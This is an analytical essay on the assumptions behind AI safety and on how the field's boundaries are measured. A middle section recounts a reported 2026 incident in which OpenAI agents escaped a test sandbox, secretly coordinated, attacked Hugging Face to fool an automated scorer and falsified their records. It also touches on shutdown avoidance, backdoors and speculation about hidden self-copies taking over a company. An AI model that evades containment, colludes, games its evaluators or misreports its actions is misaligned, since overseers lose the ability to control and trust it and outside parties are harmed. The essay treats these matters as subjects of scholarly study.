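The finding is good evidence that no explosion had begun, but weaker evidence that none is coming. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) defines a number that works like the reproduction number of an epidemic. Above 1, each improvement leads to more than one further improvement of the same size. In the paper's model, this number can pass 1 before anyone notices acceleration, and progress can be rapid while it is below 1. Good's "unquestionably" was too strong, but present data cannot rule out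 the process he described.

If AI progress stays gradual, the argument that humanity gets only one attempt at alignment is much weaker, because developers can learn from each generation of models. Research on controlling those models would still be useful, but researchers would have more time to do it.

### Intelligence, values and power

The third assumption combines two claims that Bostrom set out in a 2012 paper, *The Superintelligent Will*. One, the orthogonality thesis, is about which minds are possible. Chess programs illustrate it on a small scale. If a programmer reverses the sign of a program's evaluation, the program will search just as skilfully for ways to lose. Someone who rejects the thesis has to explain why greater intelligence would prevent this in a more general system. The young Yudkowsky, for example, argued that any mind that discovers what is right will want to do it.

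The orthogonality thesis concerns which minds are possible and does not establish how likely training is to produce bad goals. Language models learn to reason from the same human writing that teaches them about morality, so they gain ability and some knowledge of human values together.

Instrumental convergence is the name for Bostrom's other claim, that agents with very different goals would seek some of the same means. Norbert Wiener had already warned of "the dominance of the machine" in 1960, according to Wang's *Contesting AI Safety* (2024), and the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro described common "drives" of AI systems in 2008. The philosopher David Thorstad separates three versions of the claim. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, calls them:

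1. Goal realisation: power would help agents achieve a wide range of goals.
2. Goal pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to seek power.
3. Catastrophic goal pursuit: they would seek so much power that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future.

Thorstad accepts that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Similarly, power could be useful to an AI system that still cares too much about people to disempower them. The argument that AI threatens extinction depends on the catastrophic version, and Thorstad thinks its defenders mostly argue for weaker versions.

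The best-known attempt at a proof is a 2021 paper by Alex Turner, whom McLean interviewed, and his colleagues. In a simplified case, an agent can either shut down or stay on and choose one of three rooms. There are 24 ways to assign four different values to these four outcomes, and shutting down is best in only six. With 99 rooms, it would be best in only 1% of the possible assignments. Most sets of values therefore lead the agent to avoid shutdown.

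Thorstad objects that training does not give agents values at random. There are many more ways to harm an old woman who wants to cross the street than to help her, but that does not make a decent person likely to harm her. He adds that if the number of possible outcomes predicted behaviour, designers could make agents safe by offering them a huge network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that they could enter but never leave. By the same reasoning, most agents would enter it. If this prediction is absurd, it is also absurd to predict from the number of outcomes that agents will resist shutdown.

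The case for worry then has to rest on what training does. Researchers trained one agent to open chests with keys, but it learned to value collecting keys and ignored the chests when keys were plentiful. Thorstad replies that such examples involve very simple systems. When he asked GPT-4o, by then an old model, whether it would give everyone tumours to find a cancer cure faster, it refused and explained why. But Sehwag and colleagues found that models' answers are poor evidence of their behaviour, since agents used tools that they themselves called off limits.

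Most alignment research would be pointless if every version of this third assumption were false, because a more intelligent system would then behave well by default. If only the catastrophic version were false, MIRI's case for a worldwide ban would fail, but researchers would still need to stop models from cheating and harming people.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company whose website lets developers share AI models and data. OpenAI had been testing how well the agents could hack and had reduced their safeguards for the test. The agents escaped the environment meant to keep them off the internet. At first many people assumed, as Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* did, that the agents had wanted to steal the answers to the test.

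In late August, the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research published an independent investigation. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026), one of the investigators, describes how wrong her expectations had been. She reports that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart had found a way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. The agents already had a shortcut to the answers, but they expected the automatic scorer to check how they had got them. Most of the attackers were trying to learn more about the scorer so that they could fool it. Some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others, and some falsified parts of their own records.

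People disagree about what the agents were trying to do and how much it matters:

- *Nothing rogue.* Newport, in *Did OpenAI’s New Model Go Rogue?*, argued in July that getting round restrictions and hacking servers is exactly what such systems are for. In his view, OpenAI was careless with an unpredictable tool.
- *The right goal by forbidden means.* ndurner, in *The OpenAI “rogue AI” that wasn’t*, passes on the view that the models were "means-misaligned" but not "ends-misaligned". The post also reports the researcher Herbie Bradley's argument that cheating on a test does not imply instrumental convergence. The agents had not tried to preserve themselves or resist correction, and developers had already fixed smaller kinds of cheating.
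- *An excuse for bad engineering.* In AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test*, Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, says that talk of autonomy and intent helps the company avoid responsibility while making its products look powerful.
- *A major warning.* Cotra thinks the incident was more than halfway from the cheating of six months earlier to a full AI takeover. She fears that future agents could keep a hidden copy of themselves running inside an AI company and gradually gain control of it.

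Newport and ndurner wrote before the investigation, and its findings make Newport's reading hard to maintain. The tasks told each agent to exploit a particular flaw in a particular program. Attacking another company to fool the scorer did not carry out that task, even in an unusual way. OpenAI concedes in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the models' actions "were misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks".

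The distinction between means and ends also looks less clear than it did in July. An agent that risks its own task to help others is not simply trying to maximise its own score. But there may be an ordinary explanation. *The Inside Story on Why OpenAI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* (Huckins, 2026) reports that OpenAI had inadvertently trained the models to cheat and to communicate with each other. *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (Fortune, 2026) reports that they behaved worst when they had a lot of time to work on tasks that may have been impossible.

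Khlaaf is probably right that better engineering would have prevented the attack. But poor isolation only explains how the agents got out, not why so many of them used the opportunity. People can hold OpenAI responsible and still study the agents' behaviour. Cotra's "halfway" is a personal judgement, since nobody has a way to measure the distance to a takeover. It also depends on her expectation that capabilities will keep improving extremely quickly.

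### Lakatos's test

The incident gives the safety field its best chance so far to claim progress in Lakatos's sense. The field can point to a prediction about goals and power that its rivals did not share and that came true.

The case that the assumptions hold is that researchers predicted the behaviour long before it appeared. Omohundro and Bostrom argued that machines would seek similar means whatever their goals, at a time when no AI system could have done so. In 2016, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* gave the example of a robot that switches off its camera. Ten years later, agents with the harmless goal of passing a test sought access to other computers and tried to corrupt the system that judged them. The field's opponents had expected something else. Andreessen wrote in 2023 that AI has no goals, and many capabilities-first researchers expected models to behave better as they understood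 people better.

The counterargument is that this kind of cheating was already known. In 2016, OpenAI described a boat-racing program that drove in circles to collect points instead of finishing the race. The rule that training strengthens whatever earns a reward was enough to predict more cheating from more capable systems. That rule also fits OpenAI's account of how the agents learned to cheat.

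The sceptic can add that researchers changed the theory after the facts changed. The early version was about a single superintelligence with a fixed goal, and its supporters did not foresee that the most capable systems would learn from human writing and follow most instructions well. After language models appeared, many researchers turned from goals that people specify badly to goals that a model might hide.

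The theory also made a more distinctive prediction, that agents would protect their own existence, but the evidence is against this. Several agents that volunteered to take risks for the group ended their runs early. Defenders could answer that self-sacrifice makes sense if an agent's goal is the group's success. But if the theory fits both self-preservation and self-sacrifice, neither can confirm it.

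I think the weaker claim, that capable agents will often seek access and influence their developers did not want them to have, has narrowly passed the test. The catastrophic claim has not yet produced a successful prediction of its own. A better test would compare agents of different capability whose training never rewarded cheating or unauthorised communication. If instrumental convergence is right, agents should still begin to seek access and resist shutdown as they become more capable, whereas if faulty rewards are the whole explanation, this behaviour should disappear once developers correct the rewards. Researchers on both sides could publish their predictions before running the experiment.

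### The long-term future

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a war that kills everyone. Most people think the biggest difference is between peace and the war that kills 99%. Parfit thought it was between the two wars, because the survivors of the first could rebuild a civilisation that might last for a very long time. Bostrom later applied the same reasoning to space settlement and advanced technology.

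This is a moral claim about how much future people count, so no experiment could settle it. Many accelerationists agree that a vast future civilisation would be valuable, but conclude that AI development should speed up rather than slow down. Critics can deny that creating additional happy people makes the world better.

The conclusion also depends on an empirical premise, that humanity will last a long time if it survives AI. Suppose AI has a 10% chance of causing extinction this century. If other dangers carry the same risk in every later century, humanity would last about ten more centuries on average, so removing the risk from AI would add about one expected century of civilisation. If the later risk is only one in a million per century, it would add about 100,000. The argument for giving the far future priority over everything else therefore assumes that the present is unusually dangerous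 and that the future will be extremely safe.

Thorstad points out that longtermists also depend on the case for AI risk. Many name AI first when asked what threatens the long-term future. Poverty, global health and climate change become more attractive causes by comparison if the arguments about power-seeking are weak.

Longtermism depends on AI safety much more than the reverse. Häggström's argument from the lives of people alive today is enough to justify work on a substantial risk of extinction. Without longtermism, the hardest work to defend would be on very small risks, or on disasters that might happen centuries from now.

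### A technical solution from a small group

The idea that a small private team could build a friendly superintelligence goes back to Yudkowsky's work from 2000 and 2001. Other organisations later adopted versions of it. OpenAI, for example, had a team for building an automated alignment researcher.

One of the assumption's two claims is that a technical solution exists. The evidence leaves this open. Canale's trouble with hidden backdoors shows the limits of one method but does not prove that a better one is impossible.

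The other claim is that a small group can find the solution. In the 2008 debate, Hanson listed "lumpy design" among the things that let one competitor pull far ahead of the rest. A design is lumpy if its quality depends on a few crucial choices rather than many small ones. RLHF suggests that alignment is somewhat lumpy, since a handful of researchers developed a method that most of the industry adopted. The Hugging Face incident suggests otherwise, because OpenAI needed better rewards, isolation and monitoring, which are different problems for different people. So far, alignment seems to depend more on many separate fixes than on a single discovery.

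Wang objects to treating safety as mainly a technical problem. In 2022, a White House blueprint called for safety through independent audits and protection against discrimination. In 2024, a California bill, SB 1047, defined safety mainly as preventing mass casualties or huge financial losses. A model could meet either standard and fail the other. Deciding which harms to prevent, and for whom, is therefore partly a moral and political question that engineers cannot answer alone.

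If no technical solution exists, most alignment research is useful only for discovering this, and the remaining options are to limit AI or not build it. If a solution exists but needs thousands of contributors, the field can continue, though the kind of secrecy MIRI practised becomes much harder to justify.

### Whether someone will build AGI anyway

Vinge stated this assumption in his 1993 essay on the Singularity, arguing that automation gives such a large economic and military advantage that any country that forbids it only ensures that someone else gets it first. Accelerationists use the claim to argue that restraint is pointless, and Anthropic uses it to argue that careful people should take part. MIRI and supporters of a ban reject the claim. Wang also says that the path of AI adoption "is not inevitable" and depends on present policies.

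The argument is stronger when there are more competitors. Suppose each company has an independent 20% chance of building AGI within some period. With ten companies, the chance that at least one succeeds is 89%, and it falls only to 87% if one company drops out. With three companies, one dropping out reduces the chance from 49% to 36%. Few companies can afford to build the most advanced models, so the smaller number may be more realistic. Real companies' chances are also not independent, since a rival might respond to one company's withdrawal by slowing down or by hiring its staff.

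Competition does put a company at a disadvantage if it alone holds back. Justin Cappos, a computer scientist, calls this "the fundamental dilemma" in NYU's *What Went Wrong*, because companies have little incentive to adopt safety controls that their rivals don't use. OpenAI nevertheless paused some of its training after the Hugging Face incident, so companies do sometimes accept that disadvantage for a while.

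Governments and local communities can also stop projects. Cunningham and colleagues cite a count of at least 20 American data centre projects that local opposition ended in the first three months of 2026. The record for other technologies is mixed. Scientists have been able to clone mammals since 1996, and there is no confirmed case of human cloning. But in 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of babies whose genes he had edited despite a broad consensus against doing so. AI is much more profitable than either technology, which makes restraint harder, but training a frontier model requires large data centres and specialised chips, which are easier to find than a small laboratory.

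The assumption that someone will build AGI anyway does not specify when. A treaty that delayed AGI by 20 years would give safety researchers much more time, even if someone eventually built it. The main defence of doing safety research inside a company that competes at the frontier fails if the assumption is false. Even if it is true, each company still has to show that its own participation does more to make AGI safe than to bring it forward.

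## How the field's boundaries are studied and measured

Claims about what people in AI safety believe, or how separate the field is from AI ethics, usually rest on the writings of a few prominent figures. Some researchers have sought better evidence by reading the field's forums, mapping co-authorship, comparing the words in abstracts and collecting job advertisements. The field's boundaries differ from one method to the next, and some of the best-known numbers are less reliable than they appear.

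### Reading the field's own records

In a 2024 paper in *First Monday*, Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues at Princeton studied how the AI safety community forms and keeps itself going. They called the field an epistemic community and examined four sites: web forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers (which members often post without peer review) and prize competitions.

Ahmed and her colleagues argue that building the community and producing knowledge reinforce each other. They imagine a student who joins a campus group, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, takes a job building language models and spends evenings reading forum papers about how to make them safer. The community has shaped the student's reading, career and sense of what counts as a good argument.

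Later writers have described this work as an ethnography. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), for example, uses that word and says the team "observed" forums, forecasting platforms and competitions. Ethnographers normally spend a long time among the people they study, as Knorr Cetina did in physics and biology laboratories. Ahmed and her colleagues call their own work an analysis of four sites, all of which leave public records that can be read without meeting a member. They also questioned people about what working on alignment involves, but Ahmed describes that as a separate study in a podcast interview, Overthink's *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*. A talk notice from Princeton CITP, the university's technology policy centre, also lists the two as separate collaborations. The 2024 paper is therefore not necessarily an account of what safety researchers do all day.

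Public records are good evidence of what a community rewards and teaches its newcomers, but weaker evidence of what its members privately believe, because the people who post most may not be typical members.

Where the team started also affects whom it found. Ahmed told Overthink that the team began in 2022 with the FTX Future Fund, the grant-making body of Sam Bankman-Fried, then a cryptocurrency billionaire and prominent effective altruist. The team noticed that people came from a few disciplines, such as computer science, mathematics, physics and philosophy, and had read the same few books. But a search that starts with an effective altruist donor's grants will find many effective altruists, and could easily miss a professor who came to the subject through robotics with a government grant. The paper therefore gives good reason to think that a close-knit community exists, but it can't show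 what share of safety researchers belong to it.

A researcher could test whether the four sites form one community by listing the people who posted on the forums, published forecasts, wrote safety papers or entered competitions in a given year, then counting how many did more than one of these. A small overlap would suggest several communities that share a vocabulary.

The community's influence is harder to establish than its coherence. Ahmed and her colleagues point out that members work in companies, universities and policy organisations, where they have a chance to influence decisions. Tech Policy Press's *The AI Safety Community Exists but Its Impact Is Uncertain* objects that the best-known call for a moratorium drew press coverage but did not slow anyone down.

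### Counting who works with whom

Network analysis measures the field's boundaries by counting links between researchers. In a co-authorship network, each researcher is a point, and a line joins any two who have written a paper together. If the researchers are divided into groups, homophily is the share of lines that join members of the same group.

A high share of co-authorship ties within fields means little without a comparison. Suppose three safety authors, A, B and C, have all written papers with each other. Among three ethics authors, D has written with E, and E with F. C and D have also written one paper together. Five of the six ties are within a field, so homophily is 83%.

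To find out whether that could be a coincidence, a researcher can leave the ties alone and shuffle the labels. There are 20 ways to call three of the six people "safety" and the other three "ethics":

| Internal ties | Homophily | Number of labellings |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 83% | 2 |
| 3 | 50% | 6 |
| 2 | 33% | 8 |
| 1 | 17% | 4 |

The average is 40%. Only two labellings reach 83%, the real one and its mirror image, in which A, B and C are the ethics authors. The probability of doing at least this well by chance, the p-value, is therefore 2/20 = 0.10. This is not significant at the usual threshold of 0.05, and no labelling of this network could give a lower p-value. With thousands of authors, however, even a slight preference for one's own group gives a tiny p-value, so the test can show that a preference exists but not that it is strong.

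Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller found that over 80% of collaborations stayed within safety or ethics. They started with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They kept those that matched at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords, then had a language model discard the irrelevant ones, which left 6,442 papers. They dropped authors with only one paper, who made up 78% of all authors, and mapped the ties between the remaining 4,564.

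Homophily in this network was 83.1%, by coincidence the same as in the toy example. Roytburg and Miller compared the network with versions that had shuffled labels and with rewired versions, in which each author keeps the same number of co-authors but gets different ones. Both comparisons gave p-values well below 0.01.

### What the 83% means

Roytburg and Miller interpret their result as showing that more than four in five collaborations are between authors "exclusively focused" on either safety or ethics, but this is impossible under their own definitions.

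An author counts as pure safety if every keyword match across their papers comes from the safety list, and as pure ethics if every match comes from the ethics list. A pure safety author and a pure ethics author cannot have written a paper together, because the joint paper would match at least one keyword, and a match from either list would make one of them no longer pure. A network of only pure authors would therefore have 100% homophily.

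The rest of the authors are "mixed", and they make up 51% of the network. The published figures show roughly how they were counted, because the figures add up only if the count had two groups and no third one for mixed authors. Of the ties that involve a safety author, 73.5% are internal, compared with 68.2% for ethics authors. For every tie between the groups, there must then be 2.77 ties within safety (0.735/0.265) and 2.14 within ethics (0.682/0.318). That makes 4.91 internal ties out of 5.91, or 83.1%, which is exactly the published total. The same calculation also reproduces, to within rounding, the figures that Roytburg and Miller give after removing the best-connected authors.

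They must therefore have assigned at least some mixed authors to one side, perhaps the side whose keywords they matched more often. A collaboration between two mixed authors who lean the same way counts as internal, even though both have published on the other side's subjects. The 83.1% shows that people tend to work with others who lean the same way, which is a much weaker claim than that they focus exclusively on one side's subjects.

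The tendency still looks substantial. Every tie has two ends, and in these figures about 55% of the ends belong to safety authors and 45% to ethics authors. If people chose co-authors at random, about 0.55² + 0.45² = 51% of ties would be internal. A standard measure, the assortativity coefficient, gives the distance from random mixing (0) to complete separation (1):

(0.831 − 0.506) / (1 − 0.506) = 0.66.

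Part of that distance comes from the method. When two people write a paper together, its keywords count toward both their scores, so co-authors tend to get the same label. Two researchers who have published only with each other cannot get different labels. Shuffling the labels removes this similarity, so the real network will look more separated than the shuffled ones even if nobody prefers to work with their own side. A fairer test would label each pair of co-authors using only the papers they wrote without each other.

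The keywords are also imprecise. "Testing" and "validation" are on the safety list, and "copyright" is on the ethics list. "Transparency" counts as ethics but "AI transparency" as safety, so a paper that uses the longer phrase may match both. When Roytburg and Miller tested the keywords on papers they had labelled by hand, the safety list wrongly matched 41.3% of the papers it should have excluded, and the ethics list 56%. The language model later removed most such papers, but the keywords still determined whether the remaining papers counted as safety or ethics.

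Authors who have written more papers are also more likely to be mixed by chance. If one safety paper in ten contains an ethics keyword, an author with two safety papers has an 81% chance of being pure, and an author with ten has a 35% chance. This may help explain why 18% of all the authors were mixed, compared with 51% of those with at least two papers.

### Do a few people hold the two fields together?

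The study's other well-known finding is that 5% of authors carry more than 85% of the connections between safety and ethics. Roytburg and Miller took pairs of one safety and one ethics author and found the shortest chain of co-authors between them. The chain passed through the 5% of authors with the most ties 88.1% of the time. The study words the finding as "just 5% of papers", but its results table gives the figure for authors.

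Most chains between any two sets of researchers in this network run through its best-connected people, just as most journeys between small airports run through a few hubs. When the safety and ethics labels were shuffled, 86.4% of the chains between the two groups still ran through these people. The actual division between safety and ethics adds less than two percentage points, so the result is little evidence that a few intermediaries keep two hostile camps in touch.

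Roytburg and Miller also call the connection fragile because it collapses when they remove the best-connected authors, faster, they say, than in their comparison networks. Their figures point the other way:

| Authors removed | Real network | Shuffled labels | Rewired ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.1% | 86.4% | 77.0% |
| 100 | 81.8% | 77.5% | 44.2% |
| 200 | 50.8% | 47.5% | 18.3% |

The columns give the share of connecting chains that run through the top 5% of authors. This share falls about as fast with shuffled labels and much faster in the rewired networks. For the top 1%, the share drops from 58.0% to zero once 100 authors have been removed, but 1% of 4,564 is only about 46 people, so all of them have probably been removed by then.

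The divide looks smaller when measured by the distance between authors. Within five steps, 16.9% of pairs of one safety and one ethics author can reach each other, compared with 21.5% when the labels are assigned at random. But only 15.0% of pairs of ethics authors can do so, which means that, by this measure, ethics researchers are slightly closer on average to safety researchers than to one another. By seven steps, the difference between cross-group and within-group pairs is no longer significant.

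Roytburg and Miller acknowledge in the published version of their paper, which appeared in a 2026 conference's proceedings, that their data leave out journals, industry reports and influential preprints. They excluded preprints because these have not been peer reviewed and many later reappear as conference papers. This is reasonable, but it affects the two communities differently. AI ethics has two large conferences in the data, FAccT and AIES, while many safety researchers publish elsewhere. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes how people worried about existential risk built their own intellectual ecosystem outside academia. Someone who publishes only on its forums does not appear in the network, and neither does most of the research that MIRI kept private. Including this work would probably make the safety field look more separate.

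The study also doesn't compare safety and ethics with any other pair of subjects. Researchers in speech recognition and machine translation may rarely write papers together either, but people don't regard those fields as being in conflict. If homophily between such pairs is also around 80%, ordinary specialisation would be enough to explain the result. The code is public, so someone could check this fairly easily.

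### Comparing what papers are about

People who never write together may still study the same things. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared titles and abstracts instead of authors. A language model turned each text into a long list of numbers, and they measured how closely the lists point in the same direction. The measure, cosine similarity, is easiest to see with two numbers. If one abstract uses "fairness" three times and "robustness" once, and another uses them once and three times, the similarity is

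(3 × 1 + 1 × 3) / (√10 × √10) = 0.6.

Identical proportions would give 1, and abstracts with no words in common would give 0. Real systems use hundreds of numbers that reflect meaning as well as vocabulary.

By this measure, safety and ethics papers have become more alike, mostly because safety papers have moved towards ethics. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh mention that the papers may instead be converging because researchers now write with the same AI tools. One could check this by measuring whether abstracts in an unrelated subject, such as database design, have moved towards ethics just as quickly. If they have, the convergence is probably stylistic.

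They also sorted the papers by hand. Over three rounds they drew up a list of risks and remedies, and one of them assigned each paper to up to three categories. The annotator saw the papers in random order and the categories in a new order each time, which reduces the effects of fatigue and habit. But because only one person assigned the categories, nobody can tell how often someone else would have chosen differently.

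Their definition of safety is very different from the one Roytburg and Miller used. They took ethics papers from FAccT and AIES. Their safety papers came from an earlier review, 35 organisations and some individual researchers, and included preprints but not blog posts. The organisations include MIRI and Redwood Research, but also Google Research and Meta. The safety papers most often deal with badly specified systems, a category that includes overfitting and poor choices of model settings. Many machine learning researchers would consider fixing these problems part of getting software to work. A study that defines safety this broadly will find more common ground with AI ethics than one that looks only at catastrophe, regardless of what researchers in the two fields think of each other.

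Roytburg and Miller find separation in co-authorship networks, while Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh find overlap in research subjects. These findings can both be true, because two groups can work on transparency for years without sharing a co-author.

### A space between fields

*A World in which AI Evaluates AI*, a paper for the August 2026 meeting of the American Sociological Association, questions the assumption in all of these studies that AI safety is a field with a boundary. It treats AI safety as a "space between fields" where universities, AI companies, nonprofits and governments meet and exchange money, prestige and expertise. It also calls this space a trading zone, a term the historian Peter Galison used for the way physicists and engineers cooperate without agreeing on what their work means.

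The paper combines three studies. One examines how technical experiments make speculative risks tangible. An experiment can serve, for example, as an existence proof, which shows that something can happen at least once, or as a microcosm, a small version of a larger danger. Canale's planted backdoors would be a microcosm. Anyone with a few graphics chips can study a small model that hides a phrase, as a stand-in for a superintelligence that hides its intentions, which nobody can study.

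Another study maps collaborations and finds that people with hybrid credentials connect universities to companies. The boundary between universities and companies is different from the one between safety and ethics, and a researcher may often cross one without ever crossing the other. The last study looks at job advertisements, in which organisations have to define a safety expert before there is an agreed definition.

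The conclusion is that the field's ambiguities are productive, not signs of immaturity or deception. That would explain why the word "safety" has survived so many disputes over its meaning, because a professor, a company and a ministry can all fund "safety" work while wanting different things from it.

The researchers chose the publications deliberately instead of at random, so the map can show that hybrid individuals matter in those publications but not how common they are. Job advertisements show what employers want applicants to think, and comparing the advertisements with the people eventually hired would be more informative. The claim that ambiguity is productive also needs testing. If ambiguity helps people cooperate, collaboration between universities and companies should suffer where funders or regulators impose a precise definition of safety. If collaboration flourishes there instead,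 people were only tolerating the ambiguity.

### Coding texts for boundary work

None of these methods directly measures boundary work. For that, a researcher has to read what people write and code it, which means giving each passage a label according to written rules. A reasonable procedure would be:

1. Collect texts in which the same people address different audiences, such as grant applications, forum posts and evidence to a parliament.
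2. Mark every passage that contrasts the writer's group with another.
3. For each one, record the rival, the claimed difference and what the writer could gain if readers accept it.
4. Use a separate label for contrasts from which the writer gains nothing obvious.
5. Have two people code the same sample independently, compare the results and rewrite the rules where they disagree.
6. Compare the audiences.

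In Andreessen's demand that the safety field produce a testable hypothesis, the rival is the safety researcher, the claimed difference is that the rival's work isn't science, and the gain is less authority for people who want rules that would bind companies he invests in. By contrast, a paper that says it covers accidents and leaves deliberate misuse to others is probably just dividing up the work. Without the separate label in step 4, a coder looking for boundary work would probably find it even in sentences that only distinguish one project from another.

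The most important step is to compare how an organisation describes its work to different audiences. Gieryn's case about Tyndall was convincing because Tyndall described science differently to different opponents. A safety organisation that stresses extinction to a donor and cyber-attacks to a ministry would fit the same pattern. If it tells everyone the same thing, the description may just be what its members think.

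When two people code the same texts, some of their agreement is luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

To check the language model's filtering, Roytburg and Miller both judged 120 papers. They agreed on 111 and report a kappa of 0.925, but that is 111/120, the plain rate of agreement without correcting for chance. If each of them accepted about 55% of the papers, they would have agreed on 50.5% by chance, and kappa would be (0.925 − 0.505)/0.495, or about 0.85, which is still very good. The correction can be much larger when the sample is more lopsided. If both coders label 95% of passages "not boundary work", they will agree on about 90% of them by chance.

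Hand coding is slow, so some researchers use it only to develop the categories. *From Paperclips to Bombs*, a study of how the LessWrong forum discusses AI risk, starts with close reading and then uses a computer to classify posts and measure how the discussion has shifted. This allows researchers to follow a forum over many years. But words can change their meaning, as "alignment" did, while the program's rules stay the same. A program that counts uses of "alignment" would record growing interest in a single subject. Checking a sample from each year by hand would catch this error.

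Careful coding of texts can establish that a description suits the writer's interests and changes with the audience, but it cannot show motive, because the writer may sincerely believe every version.

### Insiders, outsiders and symmetry

People who study the AI safety field usually have a stake in it. McLean interviewed 17 safety experts for a safety organisation, and he explains in *Big Picture AI Safety* that he wanted to learn what the community believes, including ideas too vague or intuitive for a survey. An insider can get experts to criticise their own side, as several of McLean's interviewees did, and can tell standard answers from surprising ones. But an insider is also likely to ask how AI will cause a catastrophe before asking whether it will, and may have to work with the interviewees afterwards.

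Ahmed had the opposite difficulty. She had met members of the community for years as a graduate student at Berkeley but did not share their outlook. She told Overthink that she considered the public release of ChatGPT "a marketing stunt", and spoke of institutions that "so quickly fell for this hype". Her paper appeared in a special issue with a critical purpose. Burrell and Metcalf (2024), in *Introduction for the special issue of Ideologies of AI and the consolidation*, argued that the power, wealth and ideology of a few industrialists seem to limit what people can say in mainstream computer science publications. An outsider like Ahmed can notice customs that insiders take for granted, such as paying prizes for arguments. She may also be quicker to explain a belief by its funding than by the reasons members give.

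Being inside or outside the field does not make a researcher's findings false. The insider's interviews and the outsider's documents are most useful where they agree, and both show a small, well-connected community whose members read much of the same work and argue mostly with each other.

Bloor's symmetry principle offers a more systematic check, since it implies that someone who asks how forecasts and prizes make fears about AGI credible should also ask what makes claims about bias credible. Widder (2024), in *Epistemic Power in AI Ethics Labor*, interviewed 75 technologists, including researchers, developers and activists, about what counts as legitimate ethics work. He found that some ethics practices gained legitimacy from the authority of automation and numbers. A fairness score therefore helps make claims about bias credible in some of the same ways that a forecast helps make fears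 about AGI credible. Calling the score "measurement" and the forecast "community-building" would assume, without argument, that the score is better founded.

To test whether coders favour their own community, an editor could remove names from passages, replace "safety" and "ethics" with neutral letters, and give the passages to one coder from each community. If the safety researcher finds boundary work mostly in the ethics texts and the ethics researcher finds it mostly in the safety texts, the coding measures the coders' loyalty to their own community. Coders could often still identify the source from its topic, such as racial bias in hiring or rogue superintelligence. Passages about funding, evidence and expertise are easier to disguise, and most boundary work is about those subjects.

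## Does self-definition decide what the field studies?

AI safety organisations may describe their work in ways that suit their interests and still choose that work for good reasons. Some critics make the stronger claim that the field chooses or avoids topics because of who else works on them. On this view, a safety researcher avoids algorithmic bias because AI ethics researchers work on it, and would study it if it had first come up on AI safety forums.

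A fair test would compare two projects that would prevent equal harm at equal cost, and that equally few people are working on. If safety researchers and their funders consistently prefer the one associated with people or ideas they like, identity is shaping the research agenda. Leaving bias alone because hundreds of other people already study it would not show this, since that is only a division of labor.

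### The stated concept and the concept in use

Harding and Kirk-Giannini make the most careful case that the field's definition matters. They borrow the philosopher Sally Haslanger's distinction between a group's manifest concept, which its members think they are applying, and its operative concept, which actually determines how they use the word. For instance, a restaurant may say it requires smart dress but turn away only people in trainers.

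The manifest concept of AI safety covers all harm from AI. Harding and Kirk-Giannini call this broad definition the Safety Conception and find versions of it in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and in a statement by the US AI Safety Institute. They argue that the operative concept favours catastrophic risks from future systems and leaves bias, misinformation and privacy at the margin. Some researchers also treat AI safety as a branch of safety engineering. A strict reading of that definition would exclude Bostrom's philosophical arguments and many proposals for regulation.

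Their evidence is mainly definitions and mission statements. A 2021 research agenda by Hendrycks and others defines the subject as making machine learning more beneficial, "with emphasis on long-term and long-tail risks". The Alignment Forum is a website for safety researchers, and its main stated reason for existing is that misaligned AI may be the greatest risk civilisation has ever faced. In a 2022 overview, Samuel Bowman uses "AI safety" and "AGI safety" interchangeably, though he acknowledges that the first can have a broader meaning.

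These quotations show what prominent people emphasise, but emphasising one harm does not exclude others. Harding and Kirk-Giannini read Richard Ngo's 2020 writing on "AGI safety" as being about the whole field, but he may have meant only research on AGI. Harding and Kirk-Giannini also don't identify any project that a funder or conference rejected for addressing the wrong harm, and such rejections would be the best evidence of the concept the field uses in practice.

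Governments and companies have made some of these decisions in public. According to the Edinburgh Futures Institute's *A shrinking path to safety*, the British government limited its 2023 AI Safety Summit to grave risks from "frontier AI", meaning systems more capable than existing ones. The government later dropped bias from the remit of its own AI institute. In *AI safety on whose terms?*, Lazar and Nelson noted that big AI companies were reportedly investing heavily in AI safety while cutting the "trust and safety" teams that deal with harm from current systems. But ministers and executives have their own reasons for these choices, so these cases are weak evidence of how safety researchers choose topics.

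### The case for a broad definition

Harding and Kirk-Giannini then ask which concept of AI safety would be best. They want a concept that explains why the field's typical projects belong together and that helps reduce harm.

Proponents of the broad definition think it explains more because most technical safety research uses existing models and applies to many kinds of harm. A language model can produce both hate speech and instructions for a bomb because its training text contained both. A definition based on catastrophe would put these two problems in different fields even though they have the same cause.

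The broad definition still leaves out work on who has the right to use AI to govern people, on justice for those AI has already harmed, and on using AI to improve democracy. Much of AI ethics would therefore remain outside AI safety even if everyone adopted this definition.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini compare imaginary research communities to argue that the broad definition would also reduce more harm. In one, funders and officials judge every project and expert by how much harm they are likely to prevent. In another, only catastrophic harm from future systems counts. The first community should do at least as well, since it can fund anything the second can. Work on catastrophe would have to compete for that funding on merit, and Harding and Kirk-Giannini suspect that it would often lose.

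Critics of the narrow definition also object to it as a kind of gatekeeping. Two teams could run the same experiment on a current model, but only the team that connects it to future systems would count as doing safety research. Making that connection means assuming the results will carry over, and in practice the people who do this already accept the narrow definition.

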